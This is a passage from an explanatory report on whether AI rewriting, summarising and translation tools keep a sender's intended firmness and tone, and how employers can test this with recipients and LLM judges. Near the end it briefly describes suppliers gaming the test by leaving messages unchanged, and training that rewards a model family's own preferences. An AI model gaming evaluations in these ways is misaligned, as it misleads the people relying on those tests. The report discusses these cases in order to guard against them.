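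Summaries need a different version of these rules because they have to leave most things out. Whatever a summary includes should keep its original strength and be attributed to the right person. If it reports a decision, it should also report any unresolved objection, and it should link to the original. A human minute-taker who wasn't sure whether Tom had given way could ask him. ICSA suggests saying, "Excuse me, but just so that I am clear for the minutes". A note-taking tool could send Tom the same question before sending the notes to everyone else. The Australian statement advises boards to limit or switch off automatic distribution of AI summaries so that a person can review them first.

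A translation tool can't leave formality unchanged when the other language forces a choice. It should ask about the sender's relationship with the recipient, or explain which form it has used and why. It could also translate its version back for the sender. NCIHC suggests that interpreters do something similar when someone speaking a second language may not have said what they meant, by repeating the message back to the speaker to confirm it. A back-translation won't reveal every problem, since German *du* and *Sie* both become "you" in English, so the tool would need to note any distinction the English doesn't show.

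### When the sender hasn't decided

All of this assumes that Dana has an intent before the tool gets involved, and often she may not. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use AI tools to write 24 emails on awkward subjects, such as asking for a pay rise or ending a collaboration. The participants' goals often emerged only as they worked through drafts. They could tell a message felt wrong but struggled to explain why, and seven of the eight found ready-made tone labels too rigid or not expressive enough.

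If Dana doesn't know how annoyed she wants to sound, the tool has no settled wish to follow, and its draft may create one. She might read the cheerful version, decide she was being unreasonable, and sincerely approve it. In the University of Waterloo experiment, deferential suggestions made writers see a relationship as more distant, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

The objection is stronger for tone than for the rest of the message. Before she opened the tool, Dana knew the figures were late, when she needed them and who had to fix the problem. She was probably less sure how friendly to be. This is a reason for a tool to protect the sender's position and urgency more firmly than her warmth. People who reject a draft as wrong also have some standard in mind, even if they can't describe it.

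Sometimes the sender may also be undecided about how firm to be. The tool could then show her two versions that differ only in firmness, one worded as a demand and the other as a request, next to her original. Choosing between them should be easier than describing a tone from scratch, and her approval would mean more because she would know what she had turned down.

Yao and colleagues built a system that prompts people to consider factors such as their relationship with the recipient before it drafts a message. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for drafts from a standard chatbot interface. That is a large difference for such a small study, but a recipient can still misread what the sender meant in a good draft. A list of things to consider might also suggest ideas the sender didn't already have, just as a draft can.

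Answering a tool's questions also takes time. One participant in the earlier study described spending 20 minutes thinking about nuances before writing, which may be worthwhile for a resignation but not for a reminder about the March figures. For ordinary messages, a tool should ask only when it can't tell whether a change would affect the sender's position, the strength of her demand or the deadline. If Dana hasn't decided how warm to be and doesn't want to think about it, the tool should keep the warmth of her draft, since that is the best evidence of what she wants.

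## How could a tool's fidelity be tested and improved?

To test a tool's fidelity, a company has to compare what senders meant with what recipients understood. Pollmann and Roos did this for ordinary emails by asking sender and recipient to rate the same message. Their approach would also work for a rewriting tool, as long as senders record what they mean before they see the tool's version.

### Collecting the messages

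Suppose Dana's employer asks its staff for messages they are about to send. Each sender rates, from 1 to 7, how warm, firm and urgent she wants the recipient to find the message. She also writes a sentence saying what the recipient should do and whether this is an order, a request or a suggestion. If she plans to ask the tool for a warmer version, she rates the warmth she wants that version to have.

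Real messages are the best test material because they come with a history, but some are too confidential to share, and people will probably hold back the ones that embarrass them. The employer can fill the gaps by asking staff to write messages for realistic situations from their own jobs. It should include refusals, complaints and reminders about overdue work, since a lot of office email is hard to misread.

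Before language models could do this work, Vaish and Monroy-Hernández (2017), in *CrowdTone*, paid online workers to improve the tone of 29 emails. The emails came from 22 people who had received them and thought the tone was wrong. These recipients rated about a quarter of the originals and more than 90% of the new versions as appropriate in tone.

The study shows that real recipients will take part in such a test. They judged whether the tone was appropriate, but nobody asked the senders what they had meant. The recipients had also picked emails they disliked, which made it easier for the new versions to be an improvement.

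### Comparing the readers' errors

The employer then runs each message through the tool with several requests, such as to correct the grammar, polish the text or make it more professional. Employees in jobs like the recipient's each read only one version, either the original or the tool's. They also get some brief background, such as that Markus has been late twice before. They rate the sender's warmth, firmness and urgency on the same scales, and say what they think would happen if they ignored the message.

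Here are some invented results for firmness. Ten people read each version, and the table shows their average ratings.

| Message | Sender intended | Original seemed | Rewrite seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to extend a contract | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Third request for late figures | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Correcting an invoice | 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Reminder about a form | 4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Suggestion for a meeting agenda | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
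| Asking a colleague for a favour | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The error for each message is the readers' rating minus the sender's. For the late figures, it is −0.5 for the original and −2.5 for the rewrite. The employer should summarise these errors in several ways:

| Measure | Originals | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error, ignoring direction | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Average error, with direction | +0.17 | −0.33 |
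| Spread of the errors (standard deviation) | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| Messages wrong by two points or more | 0 | 3 |

When the errors are averaged with their direction included, the tool looks only slightly too soft, because its errors on the firm and gentle messages partly cancelled out. The worst cases matter most to someone like Dana. After rewriting, the third request for the late figures seemed exactly as firm as a suggestion for a meeting agenda.

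The original messages are the baseline because people often misread emails written without a tool too. In the invented results, the average error was 0.83 for the originals and 1.50 for the rewrites, so the tool added 0.67. An employer that tested only the rewrites would attribute the full 1.50 to the tool. The tool also made two of the messages, the invoice and the form, easier to read correctly.

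Six messages are far too few for a real test. With this much variation between messages, the error the tool added could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.8, so the employer couldn't be sure the tool did any harm. With a hundred similar messages, the range would narrow to roughly 0.45 to 0.9.

The employer should look at individual ratings as well as the average. If half the readers think Dana is furious and the other half think she is relaxed, the average rating might match her intention, but the one person who gets her email could still misread it badly.

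Senders can also correct a tool's draft before they send it, so a second version of the test could use the text each sender approved. This would show how many of the tool's mistakes people catch.

### Who the average leaves out

Testers should split the results by language background. Suppose the tool reduces the error by half a point for people writing in a second language and raises it by half a point for everyone else. If the groups are the same size, the average change is zero, which hides both effects. Röttger and colleagues found that AI raised apparent confidence most for writers who had seemed least confident, so opposite effects are quite possible. The recipient's first language also matters, since a reader may miss a hint in a language she learned at school.

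The same words have different force depending on the writer's rank. "Could you possibly look at this today?" is close to an order from the head of a department, but a trainee who writes it may wait until next week for a response. A tool that softens everyone's messages equally could therefore do more harm to junior staff. Vaish and Monroy-Hernández recorded both native language and rank, but only about five of their 29 emails came from someone senior to the recipient. An employer testing a tool has to plan to include enough messages of each type.

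Other tools need different baselines. For meeting notes, everyone on the call could write down their position and how strongly they hold it, and absent colleagues could then try to work these out from the notes. The tool's notes should be compared with notes by a competent person, since few people would read a full transcript. A machine translation should be compared with one by a human translator who has the same information about the sender and recipient.

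### Can a language model replace the recipients?

A supplier may change the model behind its tool every few months, and repeating the test with recipients after each change would take up a lot of their time. An LLM judge could repeat it instead, but the employer would first have to show that the judge's answers match people's.

It helps to ask the judge narrow yes/no questions instead of asking for an overall score. For Dana's note, one question might be whether the message says Markus has to fix the delay, and another whether it presents the regional handover only as a suspicion. The judge should see only the delivered message when it answers questions about how Dana comes across. If it also has her original, which shows that she is annoyed, it may find annoyance in the delivered message that Markus would miss.

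Haznitrama and Oh tested their judges of translated conversation by rewording questions without changing the meaning, reversing questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no, and planting errors in translations. The same tests would suit office messages. In Dana's note, a planted error might change "I need them by noon" to "It would be great to have them by noon". A good judge should detect that the demand is weaker but still give the same answer about the deadline.

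Rewording changed only 2% to 3% of the verdicts, but reversing the questions cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 96.6% to 38.6%, which suggests it had been inclined to say yes. Reversal lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 24 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only six, but GPT-5.4 caught 90% of planted errors, compared with Gemini's 81%. An employer that ran only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong judge.

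All the AI judges got worse at detecting planted errors, and agreed less with people, as the questions moved from meaning to tone and then to social fit. Gemini's overall agreement with native speakers was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although the speakers were unsure about 8% to 17% of the items, AI judges seem to be least reliable on tone and social fit, which matter most here.

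For now, a judge is best used to check position, deadlines and who has to do what, and to give early warning when a supplier changes its model. It should replace recipients' ratings of warmth and firmness only if it agrees with recipients about as well as they agree with each other. The employer should check this separately for each group of senders.

### Why planted errors are not enough

Planted errors are convenient because the tester knows the right answer, but a test made mostly of them can make a useless judge look good. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist for grading reports on computer security. A judge using it caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. That judge would be right 89% of the time if nine in ten reports were flawed, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, if half were.

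An employer should therefore include plenty of faithful rewrites in its test and report both the share of faithful rewrites that pass and the share of distorted ones that fail. Long checklists need care because each added check is another chance to wrongly fail a faithful rewrite. If a rewrite must pass ten checks and each one wrongly fails 5% of faithful rewrites, only about 60% of faithful rewrites will pass (0.95¹⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent.

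A model can't fix this by writing its own test cases. When Asgari and colleagues tried that, the judge's verdicts matched the ones the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, but the checklist passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had written the test reports to the same mistaken standard as the checklist.

### How the wording of a check changes the verdict

The same study includes a checklist closer to office work. Claude Opus wrote ten checks of whether summaries of chats and meetings were factually consistent with the originals, and Claude Sonnet applied them. One check was whether a summary reflected people's tone "without attributing feelings or attitudes the conversation does not show". Another was whether it showed how far they had agreed.

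Opus then revised the checklist to match people's standard, using 46 summaries that they had labelled consistent or inconsistent. If a speaker had mixed views, the tone check now accepted a summary that gave just one of them. The agreement check now looked for summaries that attributed one person's conclusion to several people.

Next, the researchers asked Opus to look for gaps in its checklist without giving it any labels. Opus removed the allowance for mixed views and added checks for misleading omissions and for jokes or sarcasm that a summary took literally. On new examples, the number of consistent summaries that passed fell from 40 out of 51 to 28, even though these changes sound like improvements. After another round of review it was 30, while the number of inconsistent summaries caught had risen only from 40 out of 49 to 42.

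Several checks changed at once, so the tone check may have caused only a small part of the fall. Its wording could still determine whether a summary of a reply like Markus's "I suppose we could try it" passes. A summary saying that he accepted the earlier deadline would probably pass the version that allows one side of a mixed view, but fail the stricter version for leaving out his reluctance.

The stricter version may be better for this purpose. The people who labelled the summaries judged factual consistency, and a summary can be consistent with the facts while making Markus sound keener than he was. An employer testing tone can't use that standard and instead needs labels from people who were asked whether a summary conveys each person's attitude, ideally the people summarised.

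In the security test, changing the content of the checks raised the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. All the judges were Claude models, so judges from different companies might differ more. Asgari and colleagues recommend locking any check that came from people's labels and testing each revision on labelled examples before using it.

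### Letting the sender see and choose

The simplest remedy is to show the sender what the tool changed. It could list changes to the strength of a demand separately from spelling corrections, so that Dana would see that "I need them" had become "Could you possibly send them". This is sensible and easy to do, but there is little direct evidence that it helps recipients interpret messages more accurately, and Dana may still think the revised sentence sounds firm when it no longer does.

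Yao and colleagues provide some indirect support with PersonaMail, an email-writing system that lets users select part of a message, such as the opening or the justification, and compare different approaches to it. Users accepted about 94% of the changes they tried this way. People evidently find it convenient to work on one part at a time, but their acceptance doesn't show that recipients would understand the messages better.

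Tone labels give senders less control, and most people in Yao and colleagues' first study found ready-made ones too rigid. CrowdTone's labels were slightly better. Its workers chose between formal and informal, picked from ten further tones such as "serious" and "regretful", and said how strong the tone should be. The strength setting would help Dana, who might want to be "somewhat" friendly. But the list grouped courteous, respectful and polite as one tone, and none of its labels would let Dana specify that the deadline is fixed.

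### Asking about the relationship, and remembering it

A tool can get information that isn't in the draft by asking users about their relationship with the recipient. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built a tool that turns an incoming email into a few multiple-choice questions and then drafts a reply. Users can also describe their relationship with the sender in a text box. In a laboratory experiment with 12 people and a field study with eight, the tool reduced users' workload without lowering the quality of their replies, compared with writing their own prompts.

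Those users also felt less in control of what they wrote. The relationship box was one of several features, so we can't tell from the results how much it contributed. Tenzer and colleagues' test of Japanese emails provides better evidence for asking about the relationship, since specifying it produced most of the gain in how appropriate the emails seemed.

PersonaMail lets users save their answers about a type of recipient or situation, so Dana wouldn't have to describe Markus every time she writes to him. It also records users' edits and the reasons for them, so they can reapply a preference such as "don't be too humble" with one click.

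In the test with 16 people, the first email took nearly 18 minutes with PersonaMail and about 15½ with a chatbot and Gmail. Later emails with PersonaMail took just under nine minutes. Some of this saving probably came from practice, because the later emails dealt with situations similar to the first. It is unclear how much, because nobody went back to the chatbot for comparison.

The higher quality ratings for PersonaMail are also weaker evidence than they look, because everyone used the chatbot first and rated their own drafts, which no recipient read.

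Learned preferences can also make a tool misrepresent what the user wants to say now. Yao and colleagues warn that if someone always apologises to senior colleagues, the system could keep apologising on her behalf. Similarly, if Dana saved her settings for Markus when he was still punctual, they might soften a message in which she now wants to sound different.

### Keeping the original within reach

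Markus can check a summary only if the original is easy to find. A link to it at the bottom helps a little, but he will click it only if he already suspects a problem. In Miura and colleagues' tool, clicking a question highlights the part of the email it came from. A summary could do the same for each claim, so that clicking "Likely cause: regional handover" would highlight "I think the problem may be".

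A reader with 40 emails may not click through to the highlighted source. The employer could test this by giving some readers only the summary and others the summary with its highlighted source, then comparing their errors as with rewrites. If hardly anyone clicks, it would be better to quote the sender in the summary wherever it reports a demand or a doubt.

### Changing the model itself

Developers could train their models to preserve the sender's attitude, for example by rewarding rewrites that let recipients correctly judge what the sender wanted to convey. This would directly address a problem with ordinary preference training, which rewards text people like whether or not it preserves that attitude. The idea is promising, but no published study has tested it with office messages and real recipients.

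Collecting enough human ratings for training would be expensive, so developers would be tempted to have an LLM score the tool's output against a checklist. Asgari and colleagues warn that if a model revises the checklist used to train its own family of models, the training may reward agreement with that family's preferences. If those preferences include making emails warm and formal, the training would make the tool do this more often, when it was meant to do the opposite.

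Developers also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes how its Claude models behave, but warns that their outputs might not always follow it. A rule about editing in such a document would therefore show what the developer wants, but an employer would still have to test what the tool does. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document, so it matters which model a writing tool runs on.

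### What testing costs

Senders have to take time from their work to rate their intentions and answer questions. This is reasonable for an occasional test with a few hundred messages, but few people would put up with it for every email.

The ratings are sensitive too. If Markus says that Dana's emails seem cold, Dana or her manager might find out. Even an anonymous average may be easy to trace in a team of four. People who worry about this will give safer answers, which would make the tool look better than it is. Somebody outside the team should collect the ratings and report results only for larger groups. The settings saved by tools that learn preferences need similar protection because, as Yao and colleagues point out, they can reveal whom a user fears or wants to impress.

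A supplier that knows how the test works may also tune its tool to pass. The easiest way is to leave every message almost unchanged, which would add hardly any error but wouldn't help the sender, so the test should also check whether the tool did what the sender asked.

A tool could also get accurate ratings by adding a sentence such as "I am quite frustrated about this." Readers would then know how Dana feels, but she might be mortified to have said so. Asking senders whether they would send each version should catch this. The employer can make it harder for the supplier to tune the tool to the test by keeping some test messages secret and replacing them regularly.
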